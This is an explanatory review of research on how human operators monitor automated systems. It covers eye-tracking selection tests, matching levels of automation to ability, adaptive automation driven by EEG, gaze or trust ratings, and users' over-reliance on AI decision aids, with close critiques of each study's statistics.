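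The researchers had worked out in advance which parts of the screen a good monitor should look at, and when. Applicants who looked more at the relevant parts controlled the traffic better afterwards, with a correlation of .21. The correlation was .30 for looking at the right places while the automation carried out an important operation, and .33 for time spent on relevant areas during the first 12 seconds, when the display was frozen. These correlations correspond to at most 11% of the variance in how well applicants later controlled the traffic.

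These results do not show that the test identifies people who miss failures, because the automation never failed and the applicants knew it would control the traffic perfectly. Those who looked in the right places may have learned the rules better, which would help them when they had to control the traffic themselves. Hasse and colleagues also predicted manual skill from how people watched automation, whereas Griffiths and colleagues used manual skill to predict how people supervise it.

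In *Towards a model of human monitoring performance*, Bruder, Hasse and Grasshoff compared the same applicants' eye movements with their scores on DLR's ordinary selection tests, using the two scenarios of medium difficulty. Correlations with good monitoring ranged from .25 to .54 for two tests of attention and concentration, and from .18 to .27 for two memory tests. None of the memory correlations was significant. The results don't clearly favour attention over memory, because in one of the scenarios a memory test had a slightly higher correlation than one of the attention tests (.27 against .25).

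The ability tests had no consistent relation with manual control. Bruder and colleagues conclude that monitoring needs its own test, because eye movements gave information about later performance that the ordinary tests did not. Questions about trust in technology did not distinguish the 30 best monitors from the 30 worst. The best monitors were more conscientious and less comfortable with ambiguity, which seems plausible for people whose job is to notice inconsistencies. However, the researchers compared eight questionnaire scales, so an occasional difference could arise by chance.

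Hasse and colleagues planned to add automation failures to the simulation and turn it into a selection test. Grasshoff, Hasse and colleagues (2015) continued this work in *On the development of a monitoring test for selection of aviation operators*. In *What the eyes reveal*, Bruder and Hasse (2020) then analysed eye movements in connection with the detection of automation failures. DLR still describes the successful use of eye tracking in selection and training as an aim.

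To validate such a test for hiring, DLR would need to know which of the people it selected later miss failures. Real failures will probably be too rare to show this, so the researchers would have to bring controllers back to a simulator months or years later.

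## Experiments that match the level of automation to the operator's ability

An employer could use test scores to give people different automation instead of turning away applicants who score badly. A controller who multitasks poorly might get a system that takes over more of the routine work, while a better multitasker would keep that work. Matching automation to people normally requires a crossover, meaning that poor multitaskers perform better with more automation and good multitaskers perform better with less.

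### When matching beats one good design

Suppose half of a plant's operators score low on some ability and half score high, and they catch these shares of the automation's failures:

| | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 50% | 60% |
| High scorers | 85% | 75% |
| Average | 67.5% | 67.5% |

In this crossover, operators catch 67.5% of failures on average if they all have the same display, whether A or B. The average rises to 72.5% if low scorers get B and high scorers get A.

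That gain of five points assumes that the test puts everyone in the right group. Everybody in this example scores ten points lower with the wrong display. If the test misclassifies 30% of people, the average falls to 69.5% and the gain from matching shrinks to two points. If it misclassifies half of them, the gain disappears. Assuming that test scores and true ability both follow bell curves and are split in the middle, the test would have to correlate with true ability at about .59 to misclassify as few as 30%. A test with a correlation of .30 would misclassify about 40%, and matching would then gain one point.

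Even this comparison overstates the benefit of matching, because real displays rarely have exactly the same average. If a small improvement to B let low scorers catch 65% with it, B would average 70% and would be the best single display for everyone. Perfect matching would give 75%, but matching with a test that misclassified 40% of people would give 70%, the same as the plant could get by giving everyone B without testing.

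With a bigger improvement to B, low scorers might catch 70% and high scorers 88%. The person-by-interface interaction would still be large, since low scorers would gain 20 points over display A and high scorers only three. But both groups would do better with B, so there would be no crossover. Everyone should then have B, and a test could only do harm, by leaving somebody with A. The test would help if the plant could afford B for only half its operators. Giving B to the low scorers would then produce an average of 77.5%, compared with about 73% if B went to people at random. The Clemson experiment in which decision automation helped people with low attention control most found this kind of interaction, as far as its overall accuracy scores show.

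To justify matching displays to operators' ability, researchers have to show that each group does better with the display meant for it, and that assigning displays based on an imperfect test works better than giving everyone the best single display.

### Alerts that miss targets and alerts that cry wolf

The best candidate for a crossover comes from a series of robot-control experiments for the US Army. The army was planning vehicles with a crew of three and no dedicated operator for the accompanying unmanned ground vehicle, so the gunner might have to operate it. In *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance*, Chen and Terrence (2008) had 24 students do the gunner's and robot operator's jobs together in a simulator. On each of three 15-minute drives, the students looked for hostile and neutral people around their own vehicle, looked for others through the robot's camera,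 and answered a spoken question every 33 seconds. The level of automation varied, from the robot driving itself while the student watched the video to the student steering it with a joystick.

An automated aid pointed out hostile targets with a red dot on the screen and a vibration on the matching side of the student's waist. It was right in only 60% of cases, but its errors differed between two groups of students. For one group, it marked all ten hostile targets on each drive but also gave eight false alarms. For the other, it gave no false alarms but marked only two of the ten targets.

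Students with low attention control found more hostile targets when the alerts were prone to false alarms, while those with high attention control found more when the alerts were prone to misses. The same pattern held for targets they found through the robot's camera, which had no alerts of its own.

Chen and Terrence explain this by separating two ways of depending on an alert. Compliance means acting when the alert goes off, and reliance means taking no precautions when it is silent. False alarms should discourage compliance, and misses should discourage reliance. Students with high attention control seem to have reacted this way to both kinds of error. When the alerts were prone to false alarms, they ignored some of them and missed targets that the aid had pointed out. When the alerts were prone to misses, they searched for themselves and found more targets than the aid had marked. Students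 with low attention control followed the alerts in both cases, which worked well when the alerts covered every target but badly when the aid often missed targets.

The proposed reason is that people who struggle to multitask rely on automation whenever they have it, while those who multitask more easily prefer to rely on themselves. Among the 12 students whose alerts were prone to misses, those with low attention control also appeared to rely on the aid more as the robot became harder to operate, but Chen and Terrence could not confirm this statistically in so small a group.

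Attention control in this experiment was self-reported. The students rated statements about themselves, such as that they find it easy to alternate between two tasks, so a high score could reflect confidence in multitasking as much as skill at it. Chen and Terrence cite earlier research in which operators chose manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automation. Confidence could therefore produce the whole crossover without any difference in attention. This would also fit the finding that the two groups did not differ in how much they said they trusted the aid. Some evidence suggests that the questionnaire measures more than confidence, since its developers found that high scorers were better at resisting interference in a Stroop-like task. But in the Army team's own earlier experiments, scores were rather weakly related to multitasking performance, and Chen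 and Terrence recommend adding performance tests.

The groups were also very small. The analysis divided the students by type of alert, attention control and spatial ability, which apparently made eight groups averaging three people each. Nobody used both kinds of alert, so the experiment could not measure how much any one person gained from either. Chen and Terrence report three significant interactions, but one does not appear to be significant, because the test statistic they give corresponds to a p-value of about .08, above the usual limit of .05. That interaction concerns neutral people around the vehicle, whom the aid never marked. On that measure, students with low attention control did about equally well with both kinds of alert, so the interaction would not be a crossover even if it were significant.

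If the crossover is real, it would be easy to use, because most alarms have a threshold that trades misses against false alarms, and a designer could set it differently for each operator without building a second display. The army would still have to compare individual thresholds with the best single threshold for everyone. Averaged over all the students and the three drives, those with alerts prone to false alarms found 66% of the hostile targets, and those with alerts prone to misses found 55%. If hostile targets mattered most, everyone should have alerts prone to false alarms, unless the test sorted people well enough for individual thresholds to do better. The choice is less clear if neutral people matter too, since students found 36% of them with alerts prone to false alarms and 49% with alerts prone to misses.

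A more reliable aid might make it unnecessary to match the type of error to the person. Chen and Terrence cite a review which found that alerts less than about 70% reliable are worse than no alerts at all, and both of the aids they tested were below that. In their previous experiment, which used a perfectly reliable aid, students detected more than 80% of hostile targets. *Individual Differences In Concurrent Performance Of Military And Robotics Tasks* (Chen and Terrence, 2008) reports that with that aid's help on the gunnery task, students with low spatial ability did the robot tasks as well as those with high spatial ability. No real aid will be perfect, but raising reliability from 60% to 90% might help everyone more than matching the errors to the person.

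Later work has not clearly repeated the crossover. In *Effects Of Unreliable Automation And Individual Differences On Supervisory Control* (Chen, Barnes and Kenny, 2011), operators managed four ground robots with the help of RoboLeader, a software agent that recommended route changes. Its recommendations were prone to either misses or false alarms, and either 60% or 90% reliable. Attention control affected overall multitasking, mainly on secondary tasks such as watching gauges, but the abstract reports no crossover with the type of error. *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* (Chen, 2011), which summarizes the three gunner experiments, concludes only that attention control affects how people interact with unreliable automation. Before setting alarm thresholds by questionnaire score, researchers would need a much larger experiment in which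 each person tried both miss-prone and false-alarm-prone alerts.

### Automating the tasks that people find hard to combine

Chen and Terrence varied the kind of error and measured an ability that the alerts may or may not have assisted. In *One size fits one*, a presentation of research supported by the Australian army, Greenwell-Barnden, Bender and colleagues argue that this weakness is common. Earlier studies had found inconsistent links between people's abilities and how much they benefit from automation, and could not explain the inconsistency because the automation did not target the ability being measured.

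They therefore measured multitasking ability and gave people automation meant to relieve them of multitasking. Participants took cognitive tests that produced a single multitasking score, then worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation, where they accepted aircraft entering their sector, handed off aircraft leaving it and looked for conflicts. The researchers tested participants' situation awareness (how well they knew what was going on) with questions about the traffic, such as which aircraft was on the same flight level as another. They compared performance with and without the automation.

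Multitasking ability affected how much the automation helped with acceptances and handoffs. The automation did not improve conflict detection or situation awareness, regardless of multitasking ability, but good multitaskers were better at both.

Automating the routine work of accepting and handing off aircraft did not appear to free people's attention for spotting conflicts, even among those who find it hard to divide their attention. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to improve monitoring, because spotting a conflict is much closer than the routine work to noticing that something has gone wrong. For conflict detection, the multitasking score would help an employer decide whom to assign to monitoring, but it would not help a designer decide who should have the automation.

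Greenwell-Barnden and colleagues conclude that matching automation to multitasking ability can increase its benefits, and suggest that capable operators might not need it. Withholding automation from these operators would make sense only if it harmed them, for example by worsening their performance or depriving them of practice. If it merely helped them less than it helped others, they should still have it. The interaction between automation and ability could arise in either case.

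The presentation also proposes assigning people to the roles that suit them. Brady and colleagues similarly argue that if the value of an autonomous system depends on who operates it, knowing which differences between operators matter should improve the US Air Force's selection and job placement. Placement can make use of an interaction even without a crossover. Unlike a designer who can give everyone the same system, an air force that already has some posts with a lot of automation and others with little must fill both, so it does better by putting the people who gain most from automation in the automated posts.

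None of the results above covers failures of the control-room automation. Greenwell-Barnden's doctoral thesis, *Less is More* (2023), continued the work on profiling people by the ability that the automation assists. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026), in the journal *Human Factors*, set out to examine imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control, including whether multitasking ability changes the drawbacks of supervising it as well as the benefits. The drawbacks matter more for missed anomalies. Suppose poor multitaskers gained most from the automation while it worked but also missed most of its failures. The best level of automation for them would then depend on how often it failed and how serious each failure was, and a level chosen from routine performance alone would be too high.

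### The same level for everyone

Thropp, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Adaptable Automation to Individuals*, studied both the level of automation people choose and the level that works best for them. They gave 303 undergraduates the attention control questionnaire, then asked them to imagine looking for targets with a computer that is right 90% of the time and say how much of the work it should do. The quarter with the lowest attention control wanted the computer to do 67.5% of the work on average, compared with 61.5% for the quarter with the highest. The difference was statistically significant but small. If we picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one with lower attention control would want more help only about 59% of the time.

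In the first experiment, 18 people from each group did a real task of this kind, picking out short lines and tones from slightly longer ones. They could switch between four levels of automation as often as they liked.

At the manual level, the person did everything.

At the mostly manual level, the person decided, then saw or heard the machine's answer and could reconsider.

At the mostly automated level, the machine decided and the person had three seconds to veto.

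A mixed level, which people hardly ever chose, used one of these last two arrangements for stimuli on the left and the other for stimuli on the right.

People with low attention control spent about 44% of their time at the mostly automated level, compared with 29% for people with high attention control. They also spent less time working manually, 14% against 30%. These differences are in the expected direction, but the interaction between group and level was far from significant. Thropp and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that attention control was "inversely proportional" to the preferred level. They base this on the finding that people with low attention control spent significantly more time at the mostly automated level than at the manual one, which does not show that the two groups differ. The evidence therefore establishes that people with low attention control prefer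 more automation in an imagined task, but only suggests that they do in a real one.

In the second experiment, Thropp and colleagues did not let participants choose the level of automation. They randomly assigned 32 other students from the same pool, half with low and half with high attention control, to either the mostly manual or the mostly automated level. Sensitivity (d') averaged 1.77 at the mostly manual level and 2.27 at the mostly automated one. With a neutral criterion, that would be about 81% and 87% correct. Attention control did not significantly affect sensitivity, and it did not change the benefit of the higher level.

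So the same level was best for both groups, and matching would have added nothing. Giving people with high attention control the lower level they seemed to prefer would probably have worsened their performance. The experiment had only eight people in each combination of group and level, so it could have missed a moderate interaction, but the detection results show no sign of a crossover. The workload ratings did hint at one. With the lines alone, people with low attention control rated their workload lower at the mostly automated level (39.6 out of 100, against 45.4), while people with high attention control rated it slightly higher (49.1 against 46.6). These differences were not significant either.

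The groups differed most clearly in their response criterion. People with high attention control wanted more evidence before calling something a target, whether or not they could choose their level of automation. Telling operators which error is worse might be enough to address this difference, without changing the display.

Another reason the higher level did better is that the machine itself was accurate. It correctly classified 90% of targets and 90% of nontargets, which corresponds to a d' of about 2.56. Someone who never used the veto would have matched that score, but people at this level averaged 2.27. Their vetoes seem to have overturned more correct decisions than wrong ones. This probably happened mainly with the lines, where sensitivity averaged 1.37 across both levels, compared with 2.84 for the tones.

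The mostly automated level may therefore have done better because it limited people's ability to change the machine's answers, rather than because it helped them find its errors. If the people had been more accurate than the machine, the lower level of automation might well have done better. Separate scores for the 10% of cases where the machine was wrong would show which level is better for monitoring.

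### The case for letting operators choose

Adaptable automation needs no test, because operators in effect classify themselves. In the table of displays A and B, if 30% of operators chose the display that was worse for them, the average would be 69.5%, the same as if a test had misclassified 30% of them. Choice is better than testing only if operators misclassify themselves less often than a test would.

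Thropp and colleagues conclude that they may not. Sensitivity was higher in the second experiment, where people had a fixed level, than in the first, where they chose their own.

| | Lines (d') | Tones (d') |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen level | 1.14 | 2.16 |
| Preassigned level | 1.37 | 2.84 |

Thropp and colleagues suggest that choosing was an extra task, that people failed to recognise when they needed help, or that they preferred a way of working that was not the most effective. People who could choose spent only 30% of their time at the mostly automated level when they had one task and 41% when they had two.

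But these figures come from two separate experiments with different people, and Thropp and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference between them. The averages for chosen levels also include people's answers before they took the machine's advice, while those for preassigned levels count only final answers. Since the advice improved sensitivity, this alone would make choice look worse. People who could choose also had the option of working without help, which nobody in the second experiment had.

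The results therefore provide better evidence for choosing the mostly automated level over the mostly manual one than for taking away the choice. A fairer experiment would randomly assign people to choose their own level, work at the best uniform level, or follow the sequence of levels that another person had chosen. If the last group did as badly as the choosers, the levels chosen would be the problem, whereas a better result would point to the act of choosing.

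People chose reasonably, using more automation when they had two tasks instead of one, and more for the lines, which were harder for them than the tones. A level set from a fixed attention-test score cannot adjust to such changes, or to fatigue late in a shift. Thropp and colleagues speculate that choice also helped people with low attention control avoid leaning towards one answer. These people's criterion was about equally neutral for lines and tones when they could choose, but at fixed levels they were stricter with the lines and more lenient with the tones. A designer could get some of the benefit of choice by giving everyone a higher level of automation on the harder task.

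The robot-control experiments give another reason not to rely on operators' preferences. Chen and Terrence asked students whether they had relied on the dot on the screen or the vibration at the waist. Students with higher spatial ability tended to prefer the vibration (a correlation of .51), while those with lower spatial ability preferred the dot. Chen and Terrence argue that the vibration is the better cue when the eyes are already busy, so the students who most needed to free up their visual attention may have been using it to watch the dot. Lower spatial ability could also explain why these students found fewer targets, whichever cue they used. All the students received both cues, so the experiment does not show whether anyone would have done better with only one.

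It is especially hard for operators to choose the right level of automation when the aim is to catch rare failures. They can tell whether a display is tiring or slows them down, but they often do not find out about the errors they missed. In the experiment with near-perfect automation, people who missed an error came to trust the system more, and they might well have chosen more automation if given the option. An employer who wants to leave the choice to operators could start everyone at the best uniform level and let them change it. The employer could also plant failures in a simulator and show operators how many they caught and how many false alarms they raised at each level, so that they could choose based on their performance rather than comfort.

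## Interfaces that respond to the operator's momentary state

Neither a test score nor the operator's own choice reliably indicates when attention has drifted. Some researchers have therefore tried to measure the operator's state during the work and have the system change the task or the display when that state worsens. This is adaptive automation triggered by the operator's brain activity, gaze or self-ratings.

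Adapting automation to an operator's momentary state can work only if the same person does better with more automation at some moments and less at others, and if a sensor can tell those moments apart. Matching automation to ability depends instead on different people doing best with different levels.

### NASA's brain-signal system

In the 1990s, researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center built a system that reads the operator's EEG, the faint electrical activity that electrodes pick up from the scalp. A computer measures how much of the signal's power lies in each of three frequency bands: theta (4–8 cycles per second), alpha (8–13) and beta (13–22). Beta tends to be stronger when people are alert, and alpha and theta when they are relaxed or drowsy. The system combines them into an engagement index:

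engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

Suppose beta makes up 20% of the power and alpha and theta 25% each. The index is then 20 × 20/(25 + 25), or 8. If beta falls to 15% and alpha rises to 35%, the index drops to 20 × 15/(35 + 25), or 5.

Pope, Bogart and Bartolome (1995) chose this formula by testing how several candidates behaved when they controlled a task. Under negative feedback, the system gives the person more to do when the index falls and less when it rises, which counteracts changes in engagement. Positive feedback does the reverse, which amplifies them. A good index should therefore be stable under negative feedback and unstable under positive feedback, and this formula showed the contrast best. The test shows that the index responds to the work a person is doing, but it does not show that a low value means the person is about to miss something.

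In *Empirical Analysis of EEG and ERPs for Psychophysiological Adaptive Task Allocation*, Prinzel, Pope and colleagues (2001) tested whether the system improves performance. Thirty-six students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a cross while counting occasional high tones in a stream of low ones.

Before the task, it recorded each person sitting quietly and took the average index as that person's baseline.

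During the task, it averaged the index over the last 20 seconds and updated this average every two seconds.

The person had to do the tracking by hand when the average was below the baseline, and the computer took over when it was above.

So a disengaged person got more work, which is the right remedy for underload. But someone exhausted after a long watch may also have a low index and need relief instead, so the index alone isn't enough to tell whether a person is underloaded or exhausted.

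Twelve of the students worked with this system. Another 12 each received the same sequence of switches as one student in the first group, so the switches did not depend on their own brain activity. The last 12 received a random sequence with a similar number of switches. Everyone did two 16-minute trials, one using the intended rule and one using the reversed rule.

Tracking error averaged 8.55 in the group whose own EEG controlled the switching, 11.06 in the group with borrowed sequences and 10.45 in the random group. The first figure includes the trial with the reversed rule, so it understates the benefit of the intended rule. Across all three groups, error averaged 8.91 with the intended rule and 11.14 with the reversed rule. If the rule made no difference to the other two groups, whose switches were unrelated to their own state, the first group's error must have been about 5 with the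 intended rule and about 12 with the reversed one. The first group also counted the tones more accurately than the other groups did with the intended rule, and its workload ratings over both trials averaged 64 out of 100, compared with about 88 in the other groups.

Because the first two groups had identical sequences, the number of switches cannot explain the difference. Timing them by the person's own EEG does seem to have helped. (The index was also lower during manual tracking than during automatic tracking, but that proves nothing, since the rule assigned manual tracking whenever the index was low.)

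However, the experiment did not compare the EEG system with a good uniform design. In both control groups, the automation switched at irregular times that people could not predict. A regular schedule might have suited them better. Prinzel and colleagues cite an experiment by Scallen, Hancock and Duley in which six pilots tracked better when automation cycled every 15 seconds than every 30 or 60. The EEG system switched at about the same pace, averaging 69 times in 16 minutes, or once every 14 seconds. A regular 15-second cycle, which needs no electrodes, would have been the natural comparison.

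### Does it help people catch failures?

The automation in that experiment never failed, but several of the same researchers later tested automation that did. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used the same three kinds of task as the 1993 complacency experiments: tracking, managing fuel and catching the malfunctions that an automated routine missed. The routine missed either 10% or 35% of all malfunctions.

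Students whose own EEG controlled the tracking task caught 87% of the failures, compared with 77% for students with borrowed sequences. The difference was not statistically significant. With about 18 people in each group, the true effect could plausibly be from 8 percentage points worse to 27 points better. The earlier improvement in tracking did not reappear either, and the EEG group's tracking error was slightly higher. Perhaps the method works less well when people have several tasks, or the new baseline, which came from 20 minutes of practice instead of rest, made the switches less useful.

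Bailey and colleagues did find an effect on situation awareness. After each trial the screen went blank and the students had to recall the readings on several other displays. Those who had scored high on the complacency questionnaire remembered less overall, but most of the shortfall was among those with borrowed sequences. Estimates from the averages and test statistics, assuming groups of equal size, put recall among complacent students at about 65% with the EEG system and 44% without it, and among the others at about 70% and 77%. These estimates suggest that the system helped complacent students and hurt the others, but the seven-point loss among the others could easily be due to chance. The effect was also limited to memory for gauge readings, since the system did not reliably improve the same students' detection of failures.

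In a second experiment, other students could press a key to automate the tracking for ten seconds whenever they wanted. Their partners got the automation at the same times but did not choose when. The choosers rated their workload at 73, compared with 61 for their partners, and managed the fuel significantly worse. Deciding when to turn on the automation therefore seems to be a task in itself, as Thropp and colleagues suspected. The choosers were no worse at catching failures, though. They caught 89% and their partners 82%, which again was not a significant difference.

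Sensing the operator's state would remove the burden of choosing, an advantage over adaptable automation, but a fixed schedule would remove it too. Prinzel and colleagues describe earlier work by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh in which people missed fewer failures when an automated monitoring task was temporarily returned to manual control. The benefit held for both pilots and non-pilots, and lasted longer when people returned to manual control repeatedly. An employer could schedule such periods for everyone. This schedule is the better choice until an EEG system helps people catch more failures than the schedule does.

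### Predicting a slow response before the failure

Designers of EEG systems assume they know which state is dangerous. Griffiths and colleagues took a more direct approach in their 2022 study of return-to-manual performance, which is how quickly and accurately a person steps in when automation fails. They measured several states, waited for the automation to fail and examined which states predicted a poor response.

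Participants in simulated air traffic control had to intervene whenever the automation missed a conflict between aircraft. They also rated their workload, fatigue and trust in the automation at intervals, so the researchers could relate each rating to the response that followed it.

Griffiths and colleagues' predictions here were about changes within each person, such as whether a controller who usually rates her trust at 6 out of 10 responds more slowly than usual on a day when she rates it at 8. Only this kind of result can be used to decide when an adaptive system should act. Their later study of manual skill compared people with one another, which can help an employer decide whom to hire.

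When people trusted the automation more than they usually did, they were slower to step in at the next failure, but only if their average trust was at or above the sample average. This fits the evidence that people who miss an error go on to trust the system more. It improves on that evidence because people rated their trust before the failure, so the failure cannot have affected the rating.

People who were generally less tired than others responded faster when they became more tired than usual. They may have been making an extra effort to compensate, or they may have improved with practice, since fatigue and familiarity with the task both increase during a session. Workload had no effect on the response.

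These results are a problem for most proposals for adaptive automation, which use high workload or fatigue as the trigger. A system that took work away from tired operators would sometimes have done so when they were at their quickest. Trust looks like a more promising trigger, but a system would need to know each operator's usual level of trust and how it compares with other people's. Operators would also have to rate their trust every few minutes, which would add to their work.

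A statistically reliable within-person effect can also be too small to be useful. To decide whether to intervene when an operator's trust rises, a designer needs to know how many seconds a rise typically adds to the operator's response time and how much of the variation in response time it explains.

### Watching the driver's eyes

People are most likely to encounter this kind of system in a car. Some models with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping have a camera pointed at the driver's face to detect when the driver stops supervising the automation.

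Gaze-based monitoring software estimates from the camera image where the driver's head and eyes are pointing, and classifies this as on or off the road. A timer runs while the eyes are off the road, and the car responds more forcefully the longer they stay off it.

Pradhan, Crossman and Sypniewski, in *Improving Driver Engagement During L2 Automation*, describe one such sequence, which they used as the conventional system in a simulator. (L2, or Level 2, automation steers and controls speed while the driver supervises.) After seven seconds of inattention, a light bar flashed yellow. Five seconds later, it flashed red and the seat vibrated. After five more seconds, a tone sounded as well, and the driver had to take back control.

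They compared this with a system that also used information about the road. Before each of ten events in a drive, a display in the driver's line of sight described what was coming and how the automation would handle it. If the driver was not paying attention, the system then sounded a chime, gave a spoken description and vibrated the seat. It also used a different test of attention, which drivers passed if they had looked at the road for at least three seconds in a row during the last 30 seconds.

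The two tests can give different results for the same driver. Someone who glances up for half a second every six seconds never reaches the seven-second limit, but fails the three-second test. Someone who watches a video for 20 seconds and then looks at the road for five exceeds the seven-second limit, but passes the three-second test. It isn't obvious which driver would be more likely to notice the car drifting towards a barrier. Neither test can detect a driver who is looking straight ahead but thinking about something else.

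Seven people drove with both systems while watching videos or looking things up on a tablet. They reported more trust, satisfaction and awareness of the events with the context-aware system, and about the same workload. In the seconds before a takeover, they looked at the road 77% of the time with the context-aware system and 58% with the gaze-only one. But while the automation was driving, they looked away from the road more with the context-aware system, 60% of the time compared with 52%.

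This trade-off is good for takeovers that the system can announce, but probably bad for failures that happen without warning. The context-aware system could warn of every event because the researchers had programmed the events in advance, whereas a lane-keeping system that follows the wrong line gives no warning. Drivers who trust the car more and look away more would then be less likely to notice the error. In air traffic control, increased trust was associated with slower intervention.

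Pradhan and colleagues also analysed seven people's answers to ten questions as if they were 70 separate observations, which makes chance differences more likely to look significant. An experimenter watching the drivers triggered the alerts by hand, so the study did not test how often an automatic system would sound them wrongly.

We also can't learn much from the comparison about the value of sensing the driver's state, since both systems did that. They differed mainly in the information about the road ahead, which the display showed whether or not the driver was attentive. That information was therefore largely a uniform improvement, and a car without a camera could offer it too.

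### False triggers and personal baselines

A system that monitors for a rare state will often be wrong when it reports one. Suppose an operator is inattentive for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and a sensor checks every minute. It detects 80% of the inattentive minutes but also reports 10% of the attentive minutes as inattentive. Over the shift, it will make about 19 correct reports of inattention and 46 false ones. If the interface takes a task away or hands one back after each report, the operator will repeatedly have to adjust to unnecessary changes.

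Averaging over a longer period reduces such errors, which is one reason NASA's system used a 20-second window. But a four-second lapse then changes the average by only a fifth as much as it changes the momentary reading, and the failure may already be over. A better solution is to start with a response that does little harm if it is mistaken. A yellow light in a car barely disturbs an attentive driver, so it can be wrong more often than a switch to manual control can.

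Sensors also need a baseline for each person. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023), a doctoral dissertation at the US Naval Postgraduate School, forty people did a set of simulated flight tasks with low and high workload. Their left pupils averaged 3.40 mm across with low workload and 3.45 mm with high. The 0.05 mm difference was statistically reliable because each person did both versions. But pupil size typically differed from the group average by about 0.95 mm, so a single cut-off for everyone would mostly reflect differences between people rather than changes in workload.

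A personal baseline solves that problem but creates others. Pupils were also larger in whichever ten-minute version people did first, so a baseline from the start of a session may soon be out of date. NASA's earliest version of the EEG system had no baseline and reacted to whether the index was rising or falling. It could automate a task because engagement had just risen, even if the person was still barely awake. Comparing the index with a personal average fixed this, but people are below their own average about half the time, even when they are alert enough to catch everything. A useful threshold would mark the point at which a given person starts to miss failures. Finding it requires recording many failures for that person, which is difficult because errors are rare.

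### Surprise and the cost of switching

Operators can also fail to notice that the system has changed mode. In Rowan's second study, people did the tracking task by hand for ten minutes and had it automated for another ten. Six of the first seven participants did not realise that the automation was on, despite several indicators on the screen, a change of colour and a different tone at the start. They kept moving the joystick, which had no effect, and this wasted effort left them less attention for everything else.

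Rowan then told participants to expect one manual and one automated run, and the confusion stopped. But in the third study, 15 of the 40 participants did not immediately notice when automated tracking began, even with extra training and six cues. The switches in the second study happened at set times. A switch triggered by the operator's brain activity would be even harder to anticipate, because people cannot feel when their engagement index crosses a threshold.

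Switching between manual and automatic control takes effort even when people notice the switch. Rowan found signs of higher workload for up to 30 seconds after a change between manual and automatic tracking, before automation brought any relief. This estimate is based largely on pupil size, which also increases when people are startled, so surprise may explain part of it. If the effect is real, it would never have worn off in the NASA system, which switched every 14 seconds on average. Yet the people whose EEG controlled those switches reported less workload than the control groups. The effort of switching must depend on the task, and taking over a joystick to centre a circle requires much less reorientation than taking over a sector full of aircraft.

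Rowan recommends treating a switch as a handover instead of just turning the automation on or off, and keeping the cues prominent until the operator understands the new situation. A designer could also set a minimum time between switches. Both measures would slow the system's response to a lapse.

Defenders of adaptive automation can point to *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), which tested whether people perform worse when they return to manual control. Twenty-four people did three flight tasks at once. For 18 of them, one task went through four cycles of being manual for ten minutes, automated for ten, and then manual again. Automating one task generally improved performance on the others, and when that task became manual again, people did it about as well as before.

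The result is evidence against the fear that people get worse at a task within minutes of handing it over. It is compatible with a 30-second drop in performance, because Parasuraman and colleagues averaged performance over ten-minute blocks, where so short a drop would barely show. With only six people for each automated task, they could also have missed a moderate loss. Automating the tracking helped people monitor the gauges at first, but with practice they did about as well without it by the later blocks, so operators who use a system for years may benefit little.

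Parasuraman and colleagues also planted small irregularities in the automated task and asked people at the end of the block whether they had noticed any. People reported 50% of the irregularities in tracking, 40% in gauge monitoring and 25% in fuel management. Some may have seen an irregularity and forgotten it. But regularly doing a task by hand did not ensure that people watched it closely while the computer did it.

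## AI decision aids that adjust to a user's over-reliance

An AI decision aid recommends an answer, such as a diagnosis, and leaves the decision to a person. Brain activity and gaze give only indirect signs that someone has stopped checking, but a decision aid can provide direct evidence when its recommendation is wrong, because the person either accepts it or doesn't. Several research groups have used this kind of evidence to decide what help to give each person.

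### Measuring over-reliance

A person's over-reliance rate is the number of wrong recommendations they accept divided by the number of wrong ones they see. Complacency is about how often people check, regardless of what they accept. Suppose an aid gives each of two users 50 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong.

| | Correct ones accepted (of 40) | Wrong ones accepted (of 10) | All accepted | Over-reliance rate |
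|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 40 | 4 | 88% | 40% |
| David | 34 | 10 | 88% | 100% |

Clara and David accept the same number of recommendations, but David never catches an error. Counting how often people agree with the aid would not show this difference. The over-reliance rate can also mislead, since someone who rejects every recommendation scores a perfect 0%. Researchers therefore often also report under-reliance, the share of correct recommendations a person rejects, which is 0% for Clara and 15% for David.

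An estimate of how often a user accepts wrong recommendations is very uncertain when it is based on only a few of them. Clara accepted 4 of 10, so her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%. If she had accepted one of two, the range would be 1% to 99%. If she had accepted 40 of 100, it would still be 30% to 50%.

Sorting people into two groups takes fewer wrong recommendations, provided the groups accept them at very different rates. Suppose careful people accept 5% of wrong recommendations and over-reliers accept 80%. If we show everyone two wrong recommendations and call anyone who accepts at least one an over-relier, we will be right about 93% of the time. If the rates are 20% and 60%, the same rule will be right only 74% of the time.

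### Over-reliers in a puzzle game

Much of this research uses a game that Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024) describe in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Players act as doctors treating aliens. Each case is a logic puzzle, with a list of symptoms and rules that link symptoms to medicines. The AI recommends the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one that treats fewer symptoms 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. A second-best answer earns half credit, so the AI's accuracy is 70%. Accepting a second-best or wrong recommendation counts as over-reliance.

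Immediate advice appears with the puzzle, while delayed advice appears only after the player has answered, who can then change the answer. In the larger of two experiments, with 316 people, players under time pressure accepted 59% of the AI's errors with immediate advice and 44% with delayed advice. Their accuracy was about the same, but they took 55 seconds per puzzle with delayed advice instead of 41.

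The researchers then split the players in half by over-reliance rate. Among those who saw both kinds of advice under time pressure, delayed advice raised the over-reliers' accuracy on hard puzzles from 55% to 70%. The other players were about equally accurate with both kinds and faster with immediate advice, so delayed advice improved one group's accuracy without reducing the other's. This finding was exploratory and came from only about 23 people in each half.

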